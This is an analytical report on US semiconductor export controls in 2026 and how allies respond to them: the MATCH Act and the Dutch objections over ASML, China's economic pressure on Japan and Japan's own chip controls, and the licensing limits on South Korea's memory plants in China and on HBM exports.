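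The sponsors also say that the bill would treat American companies more fairly, since US equipment makers cannot sell to some factories that their foreign competitors can supply. The bill would forbid the Commerce Department to grant an extension that would harm the technology leadership of US companies relative to allied ones. An ally cannot easily tell whether such a clause serves security or sales, and some Europeans in the 1960s had a similar suspicion that Washington was protecting its oil companies. But the bill is not simply protectionist, since it would put the same countrywide controls on American chokepoint equipment, and American manufacturers were among those who objected to the first version.

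ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but the European Community made a similar one about Soviet turbines in 1982. The argument is more convincing for simple tools than for lithography. China has had a strong reason to replace ASML since the Dutch stopped licensing EUV machines in 2019, yet older Dutch immersion machines were still worth acquiring in 2026.

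Congress was also responding to the Trump administration, which had held back from updating export controls and had loosened those on advanced chips, as Freifeld reported. The bill would therefore require the Commerce Department to act, which existing law allows but does not require.

### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version of the MATCH Act with support from both parties. By mid-July the Senate planned to include it in a large amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill.

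On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the sponsors the last approval they needed from a lawmaker, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The negotiated version, according to Faisal, combines parts of the two House texts. Allies would get the original 150 days, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

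On 8 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law, and its terms could still change. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that day that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the bill was too broad and might slip into 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. He still expected enough political support to go on restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China.

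A controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia processors to China had given the bill new momentum, although ASML was not involved. It also helped two other bills in the package, which restrict American exports. According to Faisal, the current version of the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lisa Martin's research suggests that allies would accept the MATCH Act more readily alongside a costly American ban. However, the administration could still license H200 sales to China, and the equipment controls would last more than three times as long as the guaranteed ban on Blackwell-class chips.

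### What ASML could lose

ASML had net sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, about 30 percent of them (roughly €9.8 billion) in China, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. Stanciuc puts China's share at nearly a third.

China's share of ASML's sales has been falling. It was nearly half in the second quarter of 2024, and the company has told investors to expect about 20 percent for 2026, according to Faisal. If total revenue stayed at its 2025 level, 20 percent would be about €6.5 billion.

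IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. At the exchange rate implied by Manufacturing Dive's figures, that is about €7.7 billion, or 24 percent of ASML's 2025 sales. This is nearly all of ASML's current sales in China, so it is best read as an upper limit.

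The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the bill would still allow some sales. Foreign-owned factories already in China could keep buying. ASML also sells "dry" machines, which project light through air instead of water and have a lens aperture of about 0.93. By the formula in the Dutch regulation, the smallest feature such a machine can print is 193 × 0.25 ÷ 0.93, or about 52 nanometres. That is above the 45-nanometre limit, so the substitute's minimum list probably leaves dry machines out. ASML still could not sell them to factories the bill covers, and US officials could add them to the list.

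Servicing is harder to value. A customer that cannot be sure of repairs has less reason to buy any machine, including those that remain legal. ASML would also need the US government's permission to service machines it had built in the Netherlands and sold with Dutch approval.

The losses would hurt ASML but not threaten its survival, and the company depends less on China each year. Yet the Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act more openly than it opposed any US request in 2023, when China's share of ASML's sales was rising.

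### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch foreign ministry objects to the MATCH Act mainly on grounds of jurisdiction. Stanciuc reports that in November 2026 a spokesperson said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that the government cited the economic risks for ASML. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to have the bill scrapped. Sjoerdsma was due to travel to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

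The Dutch government accepts that China's access to advanced chipmaking machines is a security problem. It still controls exports of EUV machines, and ASML has never shipped one to China. The government cited national and international security to justify its own rules on immersion machines, and in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains. The disagreement is over who decides on each licence application and whether nearly all of them should be refused.

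This difference is real, though smaller than a refusal to cooperate. Dutch officials now review each application and can approve a machine for a factory that makes car chips. A presumption of denial would end most of that discretion, even if the Netherlands adopted it voluntarily and kept its own licensing office.

The European Commission has also criticised the bill, and the EU has two laws it could use in response. Its Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, including some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If the EU added the MATCH Act to the statute's list, ASML would face penalties at home for obeying the act and in the United States for disobeying it, as Dresser's French subsidiary did with American sanctions in 1982. Because ASML needs American parts, the statute would protect it poorly.

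The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows the EU to impose tariffs and other trade restrictions on a country that uses economic pressure to make the EU or one of its members adopt a policy. A law that gives the Netherlands 150 days to change its export controls fits that description closely. Using the instrument would not force ASML to choose between two laws, but it would risk a wider trade conflict with the United States, on which most EU members depend for defence.

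### Chinese law and the risk of retaliation

Chow reported in July that Beijing had denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. In April 2026, China added regulations against foreign laws that apply outside their own country's territory.

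ASML could face conflicting legal duties if BIS refused it a licence to repair a machine covered by a service contract with a Chinese chipmaker. If ASML sent an engineer anyway, it would break American law and could lose access to American technology. If it did not, the customer may be able to sue it in China, where ASML has staff and property. The Sensor judgment of 1982 suggests that a Dutch court might not excuse ASML from its contract either, although that case concerned non-American goods and a ban without a security justification.

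Dutch controls would reduce this problem for ASML. The company could say it was obeying its own country's law, and rules against extraterritorial laws would apply less clearly to a Dutch ban on exports from the Netherlands. Those rules could still apply to a ban on repairs by ASML's staff in China, because Dutch law would then also reach into China. The Dutch government would also take over the political risk. China responded to the Dutch intervention in Nexperia by stopping exports that European carmakers needed, and it could respond to a Dutch presumption of denial in the same way.

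### Would it pay the Dutch to comply?

In the earlier inequality, an ally matches a control if P + S + F + M is greater than L + R. If the bill passed and the United States enforced it, S and L would no longer depend on the Dutch decision, because China would have fewer advanced chips (S) and ASML would lose its sales (L) whether or not the Netherlands matched. The Netherlands would then match if P + F + M were greater than R, where F now stands mainly for the value of keeping licensing decisions in The Hague.

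In the earlier invented example, an ally that gained little protection by matching US controls refused because the costs (9) exceeded the benefits (8). Removing S (2) from the benefits and L (5) from the costs leaves benefits of 6 and costs of 4, so the same ally matches. But that example assumed a 25 percent chance of Chinese retaliation. If Nexperia had led the ally to expect a 50 percent chance, R would double from 4 to 8, and the ally would refuse again, leaving Washington to impose the controls and take the blame.

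The MATCH Act could therefore lead the Netherlands to comply formally without increasing trust. It could also lead a government that agreed with the controls to stay out of them, a possibility CSIS saw in South Korea's position after December 2024.

All this assumes that the threat is credible. In 1982 European governments told their companies to ignore American controls, and Reagan lifted the controls in less than five months. The Dutch might hope for a similar retreat, particularly since the administration suspended its own affiliates rule six weeks after releasing it. But a repeat is less likely because ASML depends on American suppliers for parts it cannot quickly replace, and because Congress would have written the duty to act into law, which a president could not drop as easily as a regulation.

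### Does distrust of Washington explain the Dutch position?

The Dutch statements of November and December 2026 concern jurisdiction and ASML's business and don't mention NATO or Greenland. By itself, this omission is weak evidence that doubts about American protection played no part, because a government that still needs that protection is unlikely to say publicly that it has stopped believing in it. The Dutch government's actions are more informative.

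Dutch objections to the US imposing its rules on Dutch companies predate the current doubts about American protection. A Dutch court rejected American jurisdiction over a Dutch company in 1982, when US protection looked firm, and Liesje Schreinemacher called the American chip rules "unilateral" in December 2022, when the war in Ukraine had raised European confidence in Washington. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica five months after Trump threatened it with tariffs over Greenland, and it has not loosened its controls on EUV machines. If it had been restricting exports mainly in return for protection, a loss of trust should have led it to stay out of Pax Silica or loosen those controls.

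The change in tone has more to do with what Washington wants than with sales, since ASML had less to lose in China in 2026 than in 2024. In 2023, Washington asked the Dutch to require export licences for some machines and let them decide each application. The MATCH Act would set a deadline for them to refuse nearly all sales of a wider range of machines and restrict repairs of those already sold, and American officials would check their licensing.

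Distrust may still affect how hard the Dutch resist. Drezner's theory predicts that a government concedes less when it expects more disputes with the country pressing it, and the tariff threat gave the Dutch good reason to expect more. Snyder's account of abandonment, however, suggests that a frightened ally would avoid a public quarrel, as the Europeans did at the Ankara summit in July. Four months later the Dutch were calling an American bill unacceptable. They apparently do not think they would lose much protection by defying Washington over chips, either because they trust the guarantee to survive such a dispute or because they doubt that complying would strengthen it.

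## Japan under Chinese economic pressure

Japan has more reason than the Netherlands to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, because its government thinks a war over Taiwan could endanger Japan itself. But China can also hurt Japan more easily. Since November 2025, China has restricted exports to Japan, put 80 Japanese companies and institutions on control and watch lists, and made a Japanese chipmaking chemical more expensive to import. Although the dispute is about Taiwan, it matters for chip controls because Japan's government has learned from it how much a dispute with China can hurt and how much economic help to expect from the United States.

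### China's restrictions since November 2025

On 7 November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could amount to an existential threat to Japan. The phrase matters legally because Japanese law lets the country use force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's own survival. Beijing demanded a retraction, which she had not given by January, according to The Financial Express.

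China first urged its citizens not to travel to Japan (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*, 2025) and banned Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it prohibited some exports to Japan of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Greenberg Traurig's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan*, the ban covers sales to the Japanese military, sales for military purposes, and anything else that would strengthen Japan's military capability. The last category lets the Chinese commerce ministry block a sale to a civilian company if it thinks the goods might later be used for defence. The goods affected include tungsten, rare earth magnets, sensors and carbon fibre.

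The ban also applies outside China. If a Malaysian dealer resold Chinese magnets to a Japanese missile maker, China could fine the dealer up to ten times the value of the illegal sale. American re-export controls work much the same way.

Within days, Japanese media reported that China was delaying rare earth shipments, according to The Star's *Japan calls for 'smooth' trade after reports of China snags* (2026). In May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China had stopped exporting heavy rare earths to Japan to prevent its "remilitarization".

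China also targeted specific Japanese buyers, in two rounds of 40. On 24 February 2026 it put 20 Japanese companies and organisations on its export control list, which bars them from receiving any dual-use goods from China, and another 20, including Subaru and the electronics maker TDK, on a watch list. On 29 June it added 20 more to each list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). The June additions included the National Institute for Defense Studies and a Mitsubishi Electric defence subsidiary, according to CNA's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export blacklist* (2026). Exporters can still sell to companies on the watch list, but need a separate licence for each sale. They must also submit a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods will not help the Japanese military, according to Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese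 entities on watch list* (2026).

The South China Morning Post editorial *China's latest export controls against Japan a moderate measure* (2026) argued that Beijing had kept the number of targets small. That is a fair description of the lists, but less so of the January ban, which could affect any Japanese company whose purchases China considers useful to the military.

The measure most directly related to chipmaking targets dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to deposit thin films on wafers. Japan leads the world in producing the ultrapure grade. China opened an anti-dumping investigation into the gas on 7 January, the day after the export ban. Since 8 September, importers have had to pay customs deposits of up to 99.2 percent of the gas's value while the investigation continues, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). The affected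 suppliers include Shin-Etsu Chemical.

The timing of China's antidumping deposits on the Japanese gas makes a political motive likely. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges China to Withdraw Antidumping Measures* (2026) describes them as apparently part of a wider campaign against Japan. China's commerce ministry treats the matter as an ordinary trade case, and Chinese producers had complained that the gas's price fell by 31 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to DW. The deposits also raise costs for Chinese chipmakers, which may be why Beijing waited eight months to impose them.

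### What Washington did

Donald Trump reportedly defended Takaichi when Xi Jinping criticised her at the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the report was "inconsistent with the situation as understood by the Chinese side", according to Washinmura's *China Denies Reports of Trump Defending Japanese PM* (2026). Trump may well have defended her, but China did not relax its measures afterwards, and it listed 40 more Japanese entities the following month.

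American trade policy gave Japan little help. In October 2025, the United States and China had agreed to a truce under which China paused its rare earth controls. According to CISTEC's *米中協議の概要* (2026), both governments had mostly carried out the agreement by March and were avoiding export control changes that would seriously affect the other's economic interests. The truce had secured rare earths for American buyers, and Washington would have put it at risk by retaliating against China for cutting off supplies to Japan.

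Japan was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs. On 24 February 2026, the day China published its first lists, the United States imposed a new 10 percent tariff on all countries. The day before, Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, had asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, not to treat Japan worse than their 2025 tariff agreement allowed. Three days later he answered questions about both disputes at a press conference, published in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). He called the Chinese measures "completely unacceptable" and said that Japan would build supply chains that did not rely too much on any one country.

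This record is weak evidence of whether the United States would defend Japan in a war. The defence treaty is unchanged, and a government can stay out of a dispute over magnets and still honour a military commitment. But most Japanese people doubted that the United States would protect them even before the dispute began.

### What Japan changed in its own export controls

Japan kept tightening its chip export controls in 2025 and early 2026. The table draws on *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), which traces each change to the trade ministry's published orders.

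| In force | Change | What it means for chips |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | New "critical and emerging items" on the control list; 21 by press counts | Covers items linked to the newest transistor designs, machines for writing chip masks, nanoimprint lithography and quantum computers |
| 9 October 2025 | Wider "catch-all" controls on unlisted goods | Exporters must check the buyer and use of ordinary chips and inspection equipment, including for China |
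| 9 October 2025 | End User List grows by 87, to 835 entities | Names buyers of concern for conventional weapons for the first time |
| 14 February 2026 | Controls on equipment containing field-programmable chips (FPGAs) | Exporters can no longer avoid a licence by building a controlled chip into a larger product |
| 16 August 2026 | Longer list of technologies that companies must report before transferring abroad | Adds technology for gallium nitride substrates |

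In March 2025, Allen and Goldston found that Japan's controls on buyers and uses covered only weapons of mass destruction. The October 2025 change closed part of that gap. A Japanese company selling unlisted inspection equipment to a Chinese factory must now consider whether the equipment could help make conventional weapons. The ministry can also require a licence for a particular sale by notifying the exporter.

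None of these changes was a response to China's pressure. A government advisory council had recommended the new catch-all controls in April 2024, according to CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2025). The cabinet approved the FPGA rule on 11 November 2025, only four days after Takaichi's remarks. According to METI, Akazawa said the amendment containing the rule followed international agreements. Hamamoto notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to the FPGA provision itself, so Japan went further than the regime required.

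Japan has added little to its export controls since February 2026 and has withdrawn none of those in the table. *What Is the MATCH Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the trade ministry had listed no new chipmaking equipment by early October. On 19 October the ministry opened a public consultation on another amendment, which would, among other changes, replace the term "sampling oscilloscope" with "real-time oscilloscope".

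### Photoresists, repairs and the MATCH Act

Japan could hurt Chinese chipmakers badly by withholding photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records a pattern on a wafer during lithography. Four Japanese companies held 72.5 percent of the world market in 2021, according to The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi’s Taiwan remarks* (2026). TrendForce (2025), citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, reported that China depends almost entirely on Japanese suppliers for the photoresist used to make chips between 7 and 65 nanometres.

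In November 2025 a rumour spread on Chinese social media that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist to China and slowed equipment servicing there. Asia Times found no announcement from the government or the major suppliers. The rumour was also implausible because none of the three companies is among the four that dominate the photoresist market. In January the Japan-China Economic Association, a trade body, told the *South China Morning Post* that it saw "no apparent impact" on sales of Japanese products that China finds hard to replace.

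Tokyo had good reasons not to cut off supplies to China. The Economist Intelligence Unit judged that China had "more cards" to play than Japan. He Hui of the research firm Omdia said that a cutoff would speed up China's own production and that China could buy from South Korea or elsewhere in the meantime, according to BCCCI. She cited Japan's 2019 restriction of photoresist and other materials for South Korea as an example. Japan may also gain more from keeping the threat in reserve, because it can carry it out only once.

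Japan has been much quieter than the Netherlands about the MATCH Act. It does not appear to have published a position on the bill or its restrictions on repairs. Yet it has a lot at stake, because chipmaking equipment is its second-largest export to China, according to the office of the bill's House sponsor. Several Japanese toolmakers earn more than 30 percent of their revenue in China.

Japan has been through a similar episode. In July 2024 Washington told allies it might apply its own rules to foreign machines if companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML kept supplying China. Tokyo Electron's shares fell nearly 7.5 percent. Japan and the Netherlands objected, and that December BIS exempted both. In *Semiconductors and the US-Japan Standoff* (2026), Hamamoto expects the government to handle the MATCH Act as it handled the 2023 controls, by coordinating closely with Washington in private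 and calling the result its own decision. Hamamoto, who runs a company that sells export control software, is making an informed guess from outside the government.

Japanese law would make parts of the bill hard to match. Japan's catch-all controls let the ministry stop a sale of unlisted goods to a single factory, which Dutch law does not easily allow. But those controls are meant for goods that might end up in weapons, while the bill covers factories because they make advanced chips, regardless of who buys the chips. Repairs would be even harder to restrict, because in March 2025 Japan controlled services only where weapons of mass destruction were involved. It would probably need new rules before it could stop a Tokyo Electron engineer from servicing a machine in Shanghai.

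Tokyo has a practical reason to stay silent on the US chip-equipment bill. Supporting it would give China another grievance, and opposing it would mean arguing publicly with the United States, Japan's only treaty ally. China's foreign ministry attacked the bill on the morning Trump arrived in Beijing in May, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*.

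### Did the 2023 controls reduce exports to China?

The cost to Japan of matching US export controls depends on how much trade it gives up. In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi estimated from customs data that exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose after the 23-item rule took effect in July 2023.

The study uses data on monthly Japanese exports to 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. It compares chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machine that the controls did not cover, such as machines for making blank wafers, and compares China with the 42 countries and regions for which exporters do not need individual licences. If exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose more than both comparisons would predict, the study attributes the difference to the controls. The model also accounts for the American rules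 of October 2022.

The estimates are in logarithms, so a coefficient *b* corresponds to a change of (e^b − 1) × 100 percent. The coefficient for equipment exports to China after the controls took effect was 0.562, an increase of about 75 percent. The table converts the main results the same way.

| Japanese exports | After the announcement (April to July 2023) | Under the controls (August to December 2023) |
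|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment to China | +21% | +75% |
| Chipmaking equipment to other countries needing individual licences | −31% | +65% |
| Chip inspection equipment to China | No clear change | +110% |
| Chip inspection equipment to other countries needing individual licences | No clear change | −53% |

The increase to China persisted after adjustment for seasonal patterns and existing trends, with estimates between 70 and 78 percent. Its size is uncertain, however, because the standard error implies a range from roughly 28 to 141 percent.

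The study's data cannot show whether the controls failed, because Japanese customs statistics put all chipmaking equipment under a single code. Sales of the 23 controlled types could have collapsed while sales of older machines grew enough to raise the total. Japan does not publish its licensing decisions, so nobody outside the government can separate sales of controlled equipment from the rest.

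Chinese import statistics give some sign that this happened, though each of their ten equipment groups mixes controlled machines with uncontrolled ones. Imports from Japan of one kind of deposition machine fell by about 65 percent under the controls. Imports of one group of lithography machines rose about fivefold, and Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these were older models outside the rules, perhaps for making power chips for electric cars.

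The comparison with other countries may also exaggerate the increase. Exports to the countries with simpler licences fell after March 2023, mainly because Taiwan bought less. Suppose, for illustration, that exports to China rise by 50 percent, exports to the comparison group fall by 14 percent, and sales of similar machines do not change. The method would then show an increase of 74 percent (1.50 ÷ 0.86 = 1.74), although part of that would come from the drop in Taiwan's purchases.

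Finally, the data cover only the first five months of the controls, when Chinese companies were still buying heavily. The study is good evidence that the controls did not cause a general fall in trade at first. Lost sales (L in the earlier inequality) were therefore low for Japan as a whole, though perhaps not for the makers of particular machines.

### Sales to China since then

Japanese sales to China have since fallen. Combined sales there by Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai Electric dropped 10 percent in the financial year to March 2026, the first decline on record, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited in Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026). Tokyo Electron's quarterly sales in China fell 37 percent, from 279.4 billion yen to 175.5 billion, according to Miller's *Japan's Semiconductor Equipment Sector Confronts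 Revenue Challenges from Export Restrictions* (2026). A single quarter is a poor guide because a few large deliveries can move the total. The company's total revenue for the year still reached a record 2.44 trillion yen, according to TIMEWELL, so customers elsewhere made up for what it lost in China.

Miller blames export controls for the fall, while Nikkei Asia attributes it to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. Nikkei's explanation fits the timing better, because sales to China rose in the first months of the 2023 controls and fell more than two years later. Chinese competitors have also improved. Naura now mass-produces etching machines for 28-nanometre chips, and AMEC is testing 14-nanometre tools at SMIC, according to TrendForce. The controls may still have contributed indirectly, by giving Chinese chipmakers a reason to try domestic machines. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper,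 stresses that point, which suits Beijing's case against the controls.

The decline leaves the Japanese government with less trade to lose by tightening its controls, but it will also make the companies more anxious to keep what remains. Where Chinese machines are good enough to replace Japanese ones, a ban would bring no security benefit.

### Clinging to Washington or defending itself

Snyder's account of abandonment predicts that a dependent ally will try harder to please a protector it trusts less. Some of Japan's conduct fits this prediction, including its friendly statements after Trump cut the South Korean drills and its silence on the MATCH Act.

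Japan's export controls are much weaker evidence for this explanation. If Japan were using them to hold on to American protection, it should have offered more after November 2025, when it needed that protection most, but it listed no new chipmaking equipment in the following months. The US administration may not have asked for more. BIS issued no rules tightening equipment controls between January and early October 2026, and the pressure came from Congress instead.

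The other explanation is that Japan controls these exports for its own defence. A government that regards an attack on Taiwan as a threat to its survival has reason to limit the quality of Chinese weapons. Japanese government advisers were calling for closer cooperation on export controls before the American chip rules existed. Japan's FPGA rule also took effect a month after the United States loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200. This suggests that Japan does not adjust its controls whenever the United States does, although the cabinet had approved the rule before the American change, and officials seldom cancel a regulation at that stage.

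China's behaviour has made it easier for Japan to keep its chip controls. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to stop adding Chinese firms to export control list* (2025) reports that when Japan added Chinese companies to its End User List in September 2025, the commerce ministry in Beijing demanded that it stop. China's heavy economic penalties began six weeks later, in response to a remark about Taiwan. China may have been retaliating against chip controls when it began licensing gallium and germanium exports in 2023, nine days after Japan's equipment controls began, but the licensing applied to every country. R in the inequality is the extra retaliation that chip controls provoke. China has already stopped heavy rare earth exports for another reason, so repealing the controls would probably not bring them back.

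Japan would probably keep its licensing system if it had to continue alone, since the system costs its companies little and lets the ministry decide each case. According to Verdict, an unnamed Japanese official told Reuters in 2023 of "an odd discomfort" with the American approach and said there was no need to name a country when one could control the item. That argument supports licensing in general and would make sense without American pressure.

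If American and Dutch companies could supply similar machines, a near-total Japanese ban on selling and repairing chipmaking machines would lose Japan sales without denying China much. The safety Japan gains from a ban (S) therefore depends on what the United States and the Netherlands do. Japan could have some effect alone only where it dominates the market, as it does in photoresist, which it kept shipping to China even at the height of the dispute. Japan's own fear of China is enough to explain its existing controls. The stricter controls in the MATCH Act would require either American penalties or confidence that Washington would help if China retaliated, and Japan has seen little such help since January 2026.

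## South Korea: memory chips and factories in China

South Korea has restricted fewer chip exports under its own law than Japan or the Netherlands, but US rules constrain its companies more than theirs. Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States claims authority over it even when it ships from South Korea. Both companies also own large memory plants in China that cannot run for long without American machines and parts. The US government can therefore get much of what it wants by granting or refusing licences, regardless of what the South Korean government decides.

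### Three plants that need American machines

| Plant | Owner | Product | Approximate share of the company's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 40% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM | 40% of its DRAM |
| Dalian | SK hynix, bought from Intel | NAND | 20–30% of its NAND |

These shares are rough industry estimates from 2022 to 2025. The companies make their HBM in South Korea, so their plants in China matter for ordinary memory and storage chips.

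Samsung and SK Hynix spent more than $20 billion in 2020 and 2021 buying or building plants in Xi'an and Dalian, according to Allen and Goldston. In 2022 about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China, although some of those customers were foreign companies, such as Apple, that assemble products there.

Memory makers compete by storing more data on each chip, so a plant that cannot install newer machines gradually loses value, even if it can still repair the old ones. The American rules of October 2022 created that risk for Korean-owned plants in China because the rules covered factories making advanced memory. SK hynix had taken control of the Dalian plant only shortly before.

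### From a waiver to annual licences

BIS at first exempted the Korean plants, giving both companies a waiver in October 2022 and replacing it a year later with a broader form of validated end user (VEU) status. Suppliers can ship approved American goods to a factory with this status without applying for a licence each time. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and other agencies decides which factories qualify.

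The Wuxi plant had held validated end-user (VEU) status since 2010 and the Xi'an plant since 2013, but only for limited lists of goods. BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) extended that status to everything subject to US export rules that the plants needed to make DRAM or NAND, except EUV equipment and its parts. It also lifted the ban on Americans helping these plants make advanced chips. BIS said in 2023 that it had coordinated with Seoul to protect chip supplies from disruption, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025).

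On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the status. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) argued that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. The agency said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology.

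The change took effect on 31 December 2025. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) predicted 1,000 more licence applications a year, each requiring about half an hour of paperwork. That estimate does not include negotiations with officials. SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, later met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times in about two months and repeatedly redrafted its applications.

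An analyst quoted in The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips* warned that the withdrawal could help Chinese memory makers at the Korean companies' expense unless Washington also acted against YMTC and CXMT. The article said the withdrawal might also help Micron, the Korean companies' American competitor.

Just before VEU status ended, Washington approved a year of equipment shipments to both companies, as The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported. The annual licences limit quantities, so each company must estimate a year's needs in advance. They also give American officials a chance each year to ask for something in return, which VEU status did not.

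### A factory in New York for licences in Dalian

In 2026, SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, on the condition that it received licences to expand production in Dalian, China. It argued that extra revenue from Dalian would help pay for the American plants.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler appeared eager to find a solution when they met Solidigm executives in August, according to a source in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). But in late October Kessler repeated that the United States did not want to send China more American tools for expansion or upgrades. The company also needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on American investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting for the Commerce Department.

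Solidigm dropped the New York project on 4 December, still without the licences, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A slowdown in the NAND market contributed to the decision. Prices had fallen in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027, so the plants might have struggled even with the licences.

BIS passed up a large investment in the United States to keep its limit on the Dalian plant, which suggests that it takes the limit seriously. However, the administration was also willing to license Nvidia's H200 for China. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that Washington imposes heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. Lee also notes that China's state-run Global Times used the Dalian dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

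Even routine supplies for 2027 were uncertain. The 2026 licences covered only one year, and in early November SK hynix and the Commerce Department were still negotiating a separate licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027.

Both companies have continued to invest in China despite this uncertainty. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that they are increasing equipment spending at their NAND plants there through 2027. Samsung told Reuters that it was modernising in close contact with Washington, as Kommersant (2026) reported in October. It is unclear how these upgrades fit with BIS's policy of not licensing upgrades. Some may use machines that need no American licence, or BIS may interpret "upgrade" narrowly.

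In August Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business newspaper, reported that both companies were also quietly testing Chinese chipmaking machines in case Washington tightened its rules on exports and repairs. The machines cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones. If they prove good enough, the United States will lose some of its leverage over the Korean plants, and Chinese toolmakers will gain two of the most demanding customers in the industry. Farrell and Newman predicted that those who feel exposed to a network's central power would respond this way.

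### The HBM controls and the rush before them

BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024. A memory stack needs a licence for export to China if its bandwidth density, which is the data it can transfer per second divided by its area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. For example, a stack that transfers 460 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 4.2, more than twice the limit.

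The controls cover foreign-made HBM through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). A licence exception covers some less powerful stacks. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM controls.

Samsung shipped as much HBM to China as it could between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimate that Samsung supplied China directly with 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them in those weeks. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western makers of AI processors, so it had spare stock and a strong reason to sell it to China.

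China obtained about 13 million stacks from all suppliers and routes, which Patel and colleagues consider enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. At about eight stacks per processor, the last 7 million alone could supply roughly 860,000 processors. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

The estimate is hard to check because Samsung does not break down its Chinese revenue. Its sales in China rose 53.8 percent in 2024, to 64.93 trillion won, and analysts widely attributed this to HBM stockpiling, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025). But average memory prices rose by about 63 percent that year, so sales could have grown a good deal without stockpiling.

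Some HBM reached China after the deadline because the rule treated a bare stack differently from one packaged with a processor. A distributor, CoAsia Electronics, reportedly sent Samsung's stacks to companies that built them into packages, and Chinese buyers then removed the memory. Patel and colleagues say some of these packages contained chips that did not work. They believe this particular trade stopped after they exposed it.

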